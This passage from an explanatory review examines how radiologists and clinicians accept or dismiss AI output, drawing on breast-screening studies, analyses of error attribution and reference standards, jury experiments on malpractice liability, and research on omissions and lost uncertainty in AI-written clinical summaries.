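Readers in the NHS study had an earlier mammogram for 75% of the women with cancer whose AI flags were overruled, but for 51% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. When an earlier mammogram was available, they said it had changed their decision in 66% of the overruled cases and 60% of all cases. The paper's discussion gives slightly different figures. The AI does not analyse earlier mammograms, and 12 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said it was unreliable when there were earlier mammograms to compare.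 A spot that has looked the same for three years is less likely to be cancer, so these readers had evidence that the AI lacked. But a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged, and then the comparison would mislead them.

More detailed reasons come from GEMINI, a study in routine screening in Aberdeen by de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. For 10,889 women, two readers reached a decision without AI, with a third if they disagreed. If they decided against recall but the AI recommended it, two or three senior readers looked again with the AI's boxes. This happened 1,345 times. The senior readers recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer, and dismissed the other 1,290 flags for these reasons:

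| Reason | Share of dismissed flags |
|---|---|
| No notable change since earlier mammograms | 53.6% |
| Benign features | 30.2% |
| Calcium in a blood vessel | 7.0% |
| Scar or other change from surgery | 2.6% |
| No lesion seen | 2.4% |
| Earlier tests of the area found no cancer | 1.6% |

In about 40% of the dismissals, the readers gave a reason that implies they had looked at something in the box and judged it harmless. If any of these women has a cancer there, dismissing it was a decision error. The most common reason, "no change", is harder to classify because it could describe a lump that has not grown or tissue in which the reader sees nothing. Having one column for whether the readers saw a lesion and another for why they dismissed the flag would remove the ambiguity.

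Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 dismissals were wrong, because three-year follow-up for interval cancers is not available. The senior readers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the flags. They recalled less than 1% of the women in these quick reviews, compared with 17% when a review took between one and two minutes. Doubtful cases take longer, so the difference does not show that the quick reviews were careless.

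GEMINI also includes cases where readers reversed an earlier dismissal after an AI flag. Arbitrators working without AI had already decided not to recall four of the 11 women with cancer. If the earlier reader's concern was about the same spot, that reader had already detected the cancer, and the second review changed the decision. The AI flags may not be the only reason for the change, because the researchers had told the senior readers to recall women even for subtle signs of possible cancer.

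### Whether readers hold AI flags to a stricter standard

Consensus readers seem to treat a flag from AI differently from one by a colleague. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women alongside two radiologists, and readers then discussed the flagged cases. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results:

| Flagged by | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
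|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that about 0.5% of flags from one radiologist led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1.0% of flags from AI alone. An AI flag was twice as likely to lead to a diagnosis, even though readers were a third as likely to recall a woman on an AI flag as on a radiologist's. The pattern was similar for invasive cancers alone, which made up 13% of AI-only recalls and 3% of recalls prompted by one radiologist, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

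The readers may have required more evidence to act on a flag from the AI than on one from a radiologist. But these figures are averages and could arise without such a double standard. If AI flags tend to be either plain mistakes or clear cancers, while radiologists' flags are mostly borderline, a consistent reader would recall few of the women flagged by the AI and usually be right to recall them. The researchers plan to count interval cancers among the women whose flags were dismissed. If these cancers are more common after dismissed AI flags than after dismissed radiologist flags, the double standard will be the better explanation.

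In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only two of 65 radiologists said they trusted software for finding brain haemorrhages when it contradicted their first impression. Such distrust can be justified. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* describes 86 disagreements in which at least five of seven radiologists contradicted the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76.

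Readers accept a larger share of flags when the software raises fewer. In GEMINI, the AI's extra flags covered 12% of women, and readers acted on 4% of those flags. In the German programme described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the software triggered a "safety net" warning in only 1.5% of examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 (48%) of the 2,233 warnings they saw, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Some of the 1,156 rejected warnings may also have been correct, but the recall and diagnosis counts cannot show how many.

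### Later cancers after a human flag

Consensus readers also dismiss flags from their colleagues. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) used Norwegian records to follow 487,118 women. Two radiologists had independently scored each woman's mammograms from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and a score of 2 or more from either led to a consensus discussion. Consensus readers dismissed the flags for 30,242 women.

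About 3.9 per 1,000 of the dismissed women had an interval cancer within two years, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 among women both radiologists had scored as normal. After adjustment for age and whether it was a first screening, the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high after a dismissal (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.9). The odds of a cancer at the next screening were 2.8 times as high.

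Some of the dismissed findings were probably early cancers, but the odds ratios overstate how many. Women whom the programme had recalled and then cleared after further tests also had 1.8 times the usual odds of an interval cancer. Part of the extra risk therefore seems to come with having a suspicious-looking mammogram, whether or not readers dismiss it. The later cancer may also be in a different place from the finding the readers discussed. Martiniussen and colleagues cite an earlier review that traced only 43% of interval cancers in women the programme had recalled and cleared to the finding that had prompted the recall.

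The consensus discussions spared many healthy women further tests. If the programme had recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged, it would have recalled 10.3% of women instead of 4.1%. Even if recalling all 30,242 women dismissed at consensus had uncovered all 394 cancers later recorded among them, clinics would have examined about 77 women for each cancer found.

### Whether a faint sign should have led to recall

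In hindsight, a faint sign where a cancer was later found looks like a missed cancer. To limit this bias, Subelack, Morant and colleagues mixed 242 mammograms from Swiss women who later had interval cancers with 90 normal ones (*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, 2025). Three radiologists reviewed them without knowing where any cancer was. An AI system from another company, iCAD, could analyse 119 of the 242 mammograms. Among these 119 women, the radiologists agreed that 37 should have had further tests and found no reason to investigate the other 82.

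The AI gave a score of 50 or more out of 100 to 51% of the 37, but to only 13% of the 82. It also gave such a score to 13% of women in a comparison group without cancer. High AI scores were therefore no more common where the radiologists could see no reason for further tests than in women without cancer. A few of the 11 high scores among the 82 could reflect real signs that the radiologists could not see, but most of the AI's flags on such mammograms were probably coincidences.

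At consensus, the original readers had discussed 23 of the 37 women whose cancers deserved investigation. They had sent 15 of these 23 for further tests, which did not find the cancer, so recalling a woman for a faint sign does not guarantee an earlier diagnosis.

If readers in the NHS study had accepted every AI flag they overruled, they would have recalled 2,400 more women, including the 93 with cancer, and the recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%. The AI had boxed a cancer in only 48 of these women, or one in 50, whereas one in five of the women recalled in the AI arm had cancer. To keep the share of recalled women who have cancer close to one in five, readers have to dismiss flags that are so rarely correct, unless they can find something that distinguishes the correct flags from the rest.

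## Assigning an error to the AI, the reader or the workflow

In the study by Warren and colleagues, arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls. Some of these may not have been reader mistakes, because some of the AI's boxes were in the wrong place and some of the cancers may not have been visible yet. To assign a missed cancer to the AI, the reader or the workflow (the way a programme combines readers, software and arbitration), researchers have to reconstruct each step of the reading and estimate whether the reader would have missed the cancer without the AI too.

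### Tracing one missed cancer

Five questions cover most of what researchers need to know:

| Question | Answer | What the answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Did the AI mark the cancer in the right place? | Yes, and the reader saw the mark | Reader error |
| | Yes, but the reader never saw the mark | Workflow error |
| | No | AI error, which may or may not have caused the miss |
| Did the reader look at the cancer? | No | Failure of search |
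| | Yes | Failure of recognition or decision |
| Did the reader record it? | Yes, as benign | Failure of decision |
| | No | Unclear without gaze data |
| What did the same reader do without AI? | Reported it | The AI contributed to the miss |
| | Missed it too | The AI did not cause the miss |
| What happened next? | The reader reported it, but arbitration dismissed it | Workflow error, or an error by the arbitrators |

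Suppose a reader logs a malignant mass as benign after the AI left it unmarked. The eye tracker shows that she looked at it for 1.4 seconds. Two months earlier, reading the same case without AI, she had recalled the woman because of that mass. She detected the mass but misjudged it, and the AI's failure to mark it may have influenced her. If she had also dismissed the mass in the earlier reading, the AI would still have been wrong, but there would be little reason to blame it for her decision.

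Readers also need to mark a location when they read without AI. If a radiologist in the study by Bernstein and colleagues correctly asked for follow-up but did so because of the wrong region, and later missed the cancer with AI, the AI would seem to have caused the miss, even though the radiologist hadn't found the cancer without it.

When readers answer before and after seeing the AI output, researchers can measure the AI's influence only if the first answer differs from the AI's. A reader who calls a mammogram normal, sees no AI marks and keeps her answer may have relied on the AI or on her own judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only harmful switches as over-reliance and excludes cases where the first answer matched the AI's.

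It is also uncertain whether an error should be assigned to the workflow, because the outcome can depend on who read the case. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* covered 83,265 screening cases at a service with 11 readers. The share of arbitrated women who were recalled ranged from 0% to 100% between pairs of readers. The most extreme figures probably came from pairs with very few cases, but some women whose cancers were dismissed at arbitration might have been recalled with a different pair.

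### Why one unaided reading is weak evidence

A reader may judge the same image differently on different occasions, so if she reports a cancer without AI and misses it with AI, the AI did not necessarily cause the miss. Suppose she reports a certain faint cancer 70% of the time and the AI has no effect on her. She will report the cancer without AI and miss it with AI in 0.70 × 0.30 = 21% of paired readings, and do the opposite in another 21%.

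Now suppose that the lack of an AI mark lowers her chance of reporting the cancer to 40%. Her miss rate rises from 30% to 60%. If the missing mark never helps her find the cancer, the share of her misses that it causes is:

(miss rate with AI − miss rate without AI) ÷ miss rate with AI = (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 50%

Half of the reader's misses with AI would have happened anyway, and no single pair of readings can show which ones. The same calculation applies to the cancers that the AI left unmarked in the study by Taib and colleagues. Readers missed about 29% of these cancers without AI and 61% with it. Even if the AI caused the whole increase, it would account for only about half of the misses with AI.

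Several unaided readings would be better evidence. A reader who reports a cancer 70% of the time will report it in all five of five independent readings only 17% of the time, so reporting it every time suggests she rarely misses it. But she may remember the image by the fifth reading.

Comparing a reader with other readers avoids the memory problem, but differences between people then affect the result. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS* reports that two readers agreed on whether to recall 93.6% of 86,287 women attending their first screening. In most of these cases, neither reader wanted to recall the woman. At least one reader wanted to recall 10,721 women, and both wanted to recall only 48% of those.

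Large studies can average out some of this inconsistency. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* analysed 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of various diseases. It defined the effect of AI as the error in the unaided estimate minus the error in the aided one. If the correct probability is 90% and a radiologist says 30% without AI and 60% with it, the errors are 60 and 30 points. The AI appears to have helped by 30 points, but some of that may come from the radiologist's own inconsistency. This difference could not be calculated for 107 of the 140 radiologists, because they read each case only once, either with AI or without it.

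### The Strasbourg double readings

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi and colleagues in Strasbourg studied how second readers handle a first reader's marks. The first reader was either one of five radiologists or a commercial AI system, assigned at random. Four other radiologists were the second readers. They could keep, dismiss or add marks, and their answer was final, with no arbitration. All marks appeared as identical boxes, and for a random half of the cases the second readers knew whether a radiologist or the AI had placed them.

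Each second reader assessed 220 women, which gives 1,760 double readings of single breasts:

| First reading | Number | What the second reader did |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer marked | 316 | Kept 303, dismissed 13 |
| Cancer missed | 52 | Found 20, missed 32 |
| Healthy breast marked | 394 | Kept 201, cleared 193 |
| Healthy breast left unmarked | 998 | Left 943 unmarked, added 55 false recalls |

The second readers mainly removed false alarms, which fell from 394 to 256. The number of cancers found rose only from 316 to 323.

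The 13 dismissed cancers were probably decision errors, because the second reader rejected a mark that was on the screen. But the study scored each breast as a whole, so a mark away from the cancer could have counted as correct.

The study had no eye tracking and no log of benign findings, so it is impossible to tell which of the 32 shared misses the second reader never saw and which the reader saw and dismissed. It is also unknown whether the missing marks contributed, because each second reader saw each mammogram only once, always with the first reader's marks, which leaves no unaided reading for comparison. All the cancers were originally found through screening, so they are less likely to have been impossible to find.

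All 13 dismissals occurred when the AI read first. Based on the sensitivities in the paper, the AI and the radiologists each made about 155 correct marks, so second readers dismissed about 8% of the AI's and none of the radiologists'. Seven of the dismissals happened when the second reader knew the source and six when it was concealed. This makes distrust of AI a less likely explanation, although readers might have guessed that the AI was responsible for a mammogram with several poor marks. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the tumours may have been subtle, that false marks may have overloaded the readers, or that some boxes may have been the wrong size to draw attention.

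### Lower accuracy despite more corrections

Final decisions were correct in 80.8% of AI-first readings (odds of about 4.2 to 1) and 85.0% of human-first readings (about 5.7 to 1). Dividing the first odds by the second gives the total effect of replacing the human first reader with AI, which was an odds ratio of 0.75 in the paper's model (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.97).

The total effect combines the quality of the first reading with the second reader's response to it. To isolate the response, the researchers estimated a controlled direct effect, which compares AI-first and human-first readings while holding constant whether the first reading was correct. On this measure, second readers were more likely to reach the right answer when the AI had gone first (odds ratio 2.14, 1.45 to 3.15).

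The two results can both be true because the AI made more errors to begin with. The paper's text gives enough information for a rough estimate of what happened to them. Let *x* be the share of all readings in which both readers were right, and *y* the share in which the second reader corrected an error. When the AI read first, 26% of first readings were wrong, 80.8% of final decisions were right, and the two readers agreed 80.3% of the time:

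- *x* + *y* = 0.808
- *x* + (0.260 − *y*) = 0.803

The second equation counts agreement on right answers and on wrong ones. Solving the two gives *y* = 0.1325, so second readers corrected 0.1325 ÷ 0.260 = 51% of the AI's errors. Doing the same for human-first readings gives:

| | Radiologist first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| First reading correct | 84.5% | 74.0% |
| Wrong first readings corrected | 25% | 51% |
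| Correct first readings overturned | 4% | 9% |
| Final decision correct | 85.0% | 80.8% |

Second readers corrected about twice the share of the AI's errors, but this did not offset the extra errors. They also overturned more of its correct readings. This looks more like a general readiness to disagree with the AI than a better ability to spot its mistakes.

The AI's extra errors came partly from how the researchers configured it. They set its threshold to match the radiologists' average sensitivity, and at that setting its specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. At a cancer rate of 0.6%, they estimate 208 recalls per 1,000 screens with AI-first reading and 168 with human-first reading. A stricter threshold might have reduced the false alarms while missing more cancers, so part of the loss in accuracy is due to the workflow.

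### What the controlled direct effect assumes

Randomisation makes the mammograms in the AI-first and human-first groups comparable, but the controlled direct effect also depends on the AI's errors being comparable with the radiologists' errors, which randomisation does not ensure. If the AI's errors were more obvious, second readers would correct more of them even if they treated both sources identically.

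The AI's errors varied in how easy they were to correct. Second readers corrected 63% of its false marks on macrocalcifications (large, usually harmless calcium deposits) but only 21% of those on benign masses. Radiologists rarely mark a typical macrocalcification, so the AI probably made more of these easily corrected errors than radiologists did. The statistical model adjusted for breast density but not for the type of finding.

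The model also assumes that going first has the same effect on the odds whether the AI was right or wrong. The rough estimates above instead imply an odds ratio of about 3 when the first reading was wrong and about 0.4 when it was right, so 2.14 may be an average of effects in opposite directions. Correctness is also a crude category, because it groups missed cancers with false alarms.

A cleaner experiment would show all second readers the same marks and randomly label them as coming from AI or from a radiologist. Any difference would then come from the label. Without such an experiment, the researchers could estimate the effect separately for the readings with a concealed source. If the effect were still about 2, the marks themselves would explain it better than the readers' attitude to AI.

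The paper reports that disclosing the source of the first reading improved second readers' accuracy (odds ratio 1.58). The abstract attributes this to disclosing that the first reader was AI, but the analysis in the text pools AI and human first readers.

Other figures in the paper also disagree:

| | In the abstract or text | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity of the AI alone | 85.2% and 79.5% (abstract) | 83.6% and 71.5% (text) |
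| Controlled direct effect | 2.05 (abstract) | 2.14 (table of results) |
| Agreement between first and second readers | 86.6% (text) | 84.0% (from the counts) |
| False marks by first readers | About 306 (from the specificities in the text) | 394 (counts) |
| First-reader errors corrected | 13.6% with source concealed, 19.1% with source disclosed | 48% overall (from the counts) |

Some of these discrepancies are easy to explain. The abstract's figures for the AI alone are the final results after a second reader had checked its work. The correction rates of 13.6% and 19.1% match 60 and 84 out of 440 examinations, so they seem to be shares of all examinations, not of errors. The discrepancy in false marks is more serious, because the second readers mostly removed false marks. The estimates of 51% and 25% use the figures from the text and could change considerably if the counts are right instead.

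### When the reference standard is in doubt

An attribution can also be wrong because the reference standard is wrong about the patient. A reader who correctly rejects the AI's answer will then seem to have ignored good advice.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) scored the same answers against two standards. In a crossover study, 51 Hungarian secondary-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI classifier. The first standard was the labels from a public image repository, which had also supplied the AI's training labels. The second came from a radiologist and two trainees, who graded the images without seeing the labels or the AI's answers. These three graders judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate, and the main analysis excluded those images.

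| Standard | Images | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 15.6% |
| Expert panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 7.8% |

The gain from AI was statistically significant when answers were scored against the repository labels, but not when they were scored against the panel in the main model. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 indeterminate images. By the repository labels, seeing the AI's answer turned 116 wrong answers on these images into right ones and 26 right answers into wrong ones, compared with 68 and 33 on the other 27 images. The AI had largely moved students towards the repository's answer on images that the experts could not classify.

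Changing the reference standard from the repository label to the panel's reading also changed which answers counted as over-reliance on the AI. On three images, the AI output and the panel's reading were positive for osteoarthritis but the label was negative, so 101 answers that matched the AI output changed from over-reliance to appropriate reliance. On two others, the AI output and the label were negative but the panel's reading was positive, so 51 answers changed from appropriate reliance to over-reliance.

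It isn't clear that the panel was right. Its members' independent grades agreed only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they tended to give higher grades than the repository. The study shows that the conclusions depend on which standard is used, but it doesn't establish which standard is correct.

The amount of over-reliance also depends on how it is defined. Baltay and colleagues counted every answer that agreed with a wrong AI answer, including those the student had given before seeing it. By the repository labels, about 400 of 2,550 answers met this definition. Students changed only 59 answers from right to wrong after seeing the AI output, so at most 59 were over-reliance under the definition in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*.

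In some studies, AI helps create the reference standard. *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies* compared the original pathologist's diagnoses with those a second pathologist made using AI, although the paper says this was not an independent gold standard. If the AI leads the second pathologist to miss an abnormality, the original pathologist's correct diagnosis looks like a false alarm. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on a study of animal X-rays, criticises that study for including the AI's answer in the majority vote that defined the truth. When the radiologists split evenly, the AI's vote would have broken the tie, so its answer would have counted as correct.

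A standard can also hide errors that everyone made. Of the 44 studies in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for finding inflammation at the tips of tooth roots, 33 used a human reading of the same image as the standard. In an experiment on human jaws that the review cites, readers of single digital X-rays found only 27% of the lesions that tissue analysis confirmed. If the standard had been another reading of the same X-ray, most of the lesions they missed would not have counted as errors. In breast screening, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, six of 13 studies also counted only cancers found at screening, so a cancer that the AI and the readers all missed would never appear as an error.

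### Blame in court

Courts ask whether the radiologist met the duty of care, which is a different question from what caused the miss. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented lawsuits. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what it had found:

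| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. An AI flag makes a failure of search less likely, so jurors had some reason to judge the mistake differently, but they may also have overestimated how reliable AI is. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people often assume AI gets everything right. Hindsight may add to the effect, because a correct AI mark in the patient's file shows jurors the abnormality. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to convince them that missing it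 was excusable.

In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, all 282 jurors considered a case in which the AI had flagged the bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI result, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with the AI result, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

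The double reading gives stronger evidence that the error was the radiologist's, because the radiologist missed the bleed unaided and then rejected a correct flag. Jurors were still more lenient. They may have seen a second look as a sign of care, but Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study did not explore their reasons.

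Experiments on treatment advice also suggest that disagreeing with AI makes a doctor look worse. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated an American experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* In the repeat, participants read about a cancer patient harmed by either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision had been. Rearranging the American ratings by the dose the patient received separates the effect of the treatment from that of agreeing with the AI:

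| | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor rejected the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, agreeing with the AI raised the rating by 0.42 points, although the patient came to harm in every version.

If radiologists expect to be judged this way, they have a reason to act on AI marks they do not believe, as two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the brain-bleed experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients face anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result. In a reader study that records only recalls, such a test would count as a commission error, even though the reader had judged the finding correctly.

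## How the stages change when the AI output is a written summary

Clinicians also receive AI output as text. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, condenses a patient's record or a recorded consultation into an AI summary, and a clinician uses it to plan treatment or signs it as part of the record. Like a radiologist, she can fail to look, fail to notice or misjudge, but each failure takes a different form:

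| | Image with an AI mark | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | The evidence is on the screen, and the mark points to it | The evidence is in the record, which the clinician has to know or open |
| Recognising | The reader notices a shape that differs from healthy tissue | The clinician notices that a sentence conflicts with the record, or that a fact is missing |
| Deciding | The reader judges whether the finding is suspicious | The text may already contain a judgement, which the clinician accepts or questions |
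| Acting | The reader recalls the patient or does not | The clinician edits the text, changes the treatment, does both or does neither |

### Checking a sentence against the record

A radiologist who doubts an AI mark can look again at the tissue inside it, but a clinician who doubts a sentence in an AI summary has to check it against the patient's record. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, one AI summary mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". According to the full record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that could have shown worsening control. The sentence is plausible, and the rater identified the error by reviewing the record.

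Checking every sentence this way would cancel much of the time saved. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the AI condensed the notes in one set of hospital records from an average of about 360 sentences per patient to about 36. *EHRSummarizer* (2026) warns that such a summary is a compressed version of the data and no substitute for the source records.

Clinicians often read only a small part of a patient's records. Chen, Hribar and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*, used computer logs from 9,775 follow-up visits and found that ophthalmologists opened a median of one note per visit, and on average 2.6% of those available. This suggests that many errors in a summary would go unchecked unless something made the clinician suspicious, although the notes in this study were written by people. The low figure is not evidence of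 carelessness, since an eye doctor may not need most of the notes.

A written summary changes what counts as automation bias. A radiologist who accepts a false mark on an image has the contrary evidence in front of her, but a clinician who accepts a false sentence in a summary may have none unless she has opened the record. The clinician's mistake may have been not to check, and whether that was unreasonable depends on how often the summaries are wrong and how much harm an error could do.

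### Judgements already in the text

A summary with the sentence "pneumonia confirmed" gives the clinician a conclusion without the finding it is based on. If the radiologist wrote "possible pneumonia", the language model has in effect made the decision, and the clinician cannot tell this from the summary.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested how often models change a diagnosis in this way. They gave three models 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 phrases expressing how certain a finding was. When the models summarised a document for a clinician taking over the patient's care, they mentioned only 50% to 55% of the findings. Of those, 43% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, and 38% to 42% became definite statements. When the models were instructed to preserve uncertainty, 24% to 29% still became definite. These figures cover more than tentative diagnoses,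 because about a third of the phrases were denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia". The researchers also extracted the phrases automatically, and reviewers judged only 82% of a sample correct.

An unsupported diagnosis can also pass from one AI-written note to the next. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) had one model add a tentative diagnosis to a note although nothing in the record supported it. A second model then summarised the hospital stay. The added diagnosis reappeared in 25% of summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it was one that rarely does. At most 0.6% of the summaries stated the diagnosis as confirmed, so here the uncertainty survived. The models and documents differed from those of Du and colleagues. The added diagnoses were also explicitly worded as unresolved, which may have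 made the uncertainty harder to lose.

A "possible" diagnosis can still do harm. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 of these cases and agreed that 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of the 14 reappeared in the summary, and the reviewer rated five of those as likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. A clinician who checks the source might still miss such an error, because the diagnosis does appear in an earlier note. They would have to read further to discover that no test or examination supports it.

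Both experiments measured what language models write. They do not show how often clinicians notice.

### Omissions

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. They checked every sentence of the note against the transcript and labelled unsupported sentences as hallucinations. They then went through the transcript and labelled every clinically relevant sentence missing from the note as an omission. Errors that could change the diagnosis or treatment counted as major.

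The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences. Because transcripts are much longer than notes, the difference in counts was larger than this difference of a little over twofold in rates. There were 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note, a ninefold difference. Among major errors, the difference was about threefold, with 0.19 hallucinations and 0.64 omissions per note.

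To count omissions, researchers must first decide what belongs in a summary. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained software to predict which sentences of a record a clinician would include, and treated any predicted sentence missing from the AI summary as a possible omission. Two clinicians reviewed 250 of these from 25 hospital stays. At least one clinician confirmed 141 and both confirmed 71, an average of 5.6 or 2.8 omissions per summary, depending on whether one clinician's confirmation is enough.

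Clinicians also leave information out of the notes they write. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, the researchers found six omissions in 50 AI drafts and checked whether six physicians had included the same items in notes they wrote without AI. In 21 of 36 notes, they had not. A clinician who leaves such an omission uncorrected may have noticed it and reasonably decided that it did not matter.

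Researchers cannot use eye tracking to classify missed omissions the way they classify missed cancers, because an allergy left out of the summary has no position in it. They could track gaze on the patient's record instead, but only if the clinician opens it. A clinician who never looks at the allergy in the record has made something like a search error, and one who reads it but still leaves it out of the summary has probably made a decision error.

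Software that checks AI notes also has trouble with omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took correct consultation notes and made flawed copies, removing a fact from some and adding or altering one in others. Language models then judged the notes against the transcripts. Eight versions of the AI judge ranked the correct note above its flawed copy 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions, where guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves the judge no text to check. The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 37% of notes with omissions, along with 6% of correct notes.

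Clinicians may not share this weakness to the same degree, but Fox and colleagues did not test clinicians. A doctor expects every admission summary to mention allergies, so she may notice when one does not. She doesn't expect a summary to mention an incidental spot on a scan, so she may be less likely to notice if it is left out. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, says that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to identify because they must recognise what is absent.

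### Facts, errors and gaps

A clinician reading a summary can notice a fact about the patient, an error in the text, or a missing fact. An invented example shows why a study should record these separately. A 68-year-old smoker is in hospital with a cough and fever:

| In the record | In the AI summary |
|---|---|
| Takes warfarin, a blood thinner | "Takes warfarin" |
| X-ray report: "possible pneumonia" | "Pneumonia confirmed" |
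| X-ray report: "repeat X-ray in six weeks" | Nothing |

Noticing and acting can come apart for all three:

| | Noticed, but not acted on | Acted on, but not noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Patient fact: warfarin | The doctor knows that antibiotics can strengthen warfarin, but decides that the blood test already booked for next week is soon enough | The ward orders an early blood test for everyone on warfarin, and the doctor never registers that this patient takes it |
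| Error: "confirmed" | She opens the X-ray report and sees "possible", but leaves the summary alone because the treatment would be the same | She shortens the sentence to "on antibiotics for chest infection" to save space, which happens to remove the false claim |
| Missing fact: repeat X-ray | She reads the recommendation in the report and assumes that the family doctor will arrange it | She orders a repeat X-ray because she does so for every smoker with pneumonia |

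Researchers who looked only at the final summary and treatment plan would credit the doctor with everything in the right-hand column and nothing in the middle one. Leaving "confirmed" in the summary could still matter later if the patient doesn't improve and another doctor relies on that word.

### Measures and their flaws

Gaze on a sentence in the summary shows little more than that the clinician probably read it. People tend to read a short text from beginning to end, so they would look at most sentences, and a long look may mean that a sentence is badly written. Gaze on the patient's record is more informative. For *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data*, researchers tracked physicians' eyes as they prepared to present intensive care patients, then had them tick the items they considered relevant. The study involved no AI summary, but if it had, the same method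 could have distinguished a physician who never looked at a fact the summary omitted from one who looked at it and thought it irrelevant.

Record systems can log which notes a clinician opens, but researchers have to arrange for this in advance. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* could not relate the quality of physicians' own summaries to the notes they had read, because nobody had tracked those notes. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, now links every fact in its AI summaries to the source, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Logging clicks on such links would show which sentences clinicians checked. However, a click does not prove that they read the right passage, and a doctor who saw the patient yesterday may know the answer without clicking. Click logs also cannot show whether clinicians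 looked for facts the summary omitted, because those facts have no links.

Flags are the most direct record of what clinicians notice. Bedi and colleagues asked clinicians to highlight source sentences that were missing from the summary, and separately to edit the summary, so their data distinguish noticing an omission from correcting it. When software helps, researchers using flags have to decide whether omissions it displayed count as detected by the clinician. With software that pointed out likely omissions, the clinicians' own detection rate was 60%, but the paper also reports an "assisted" rate of 79%, which apparently includes omissions that the software displayed. Asking for flags may also make clinicians check more carefully than usual.

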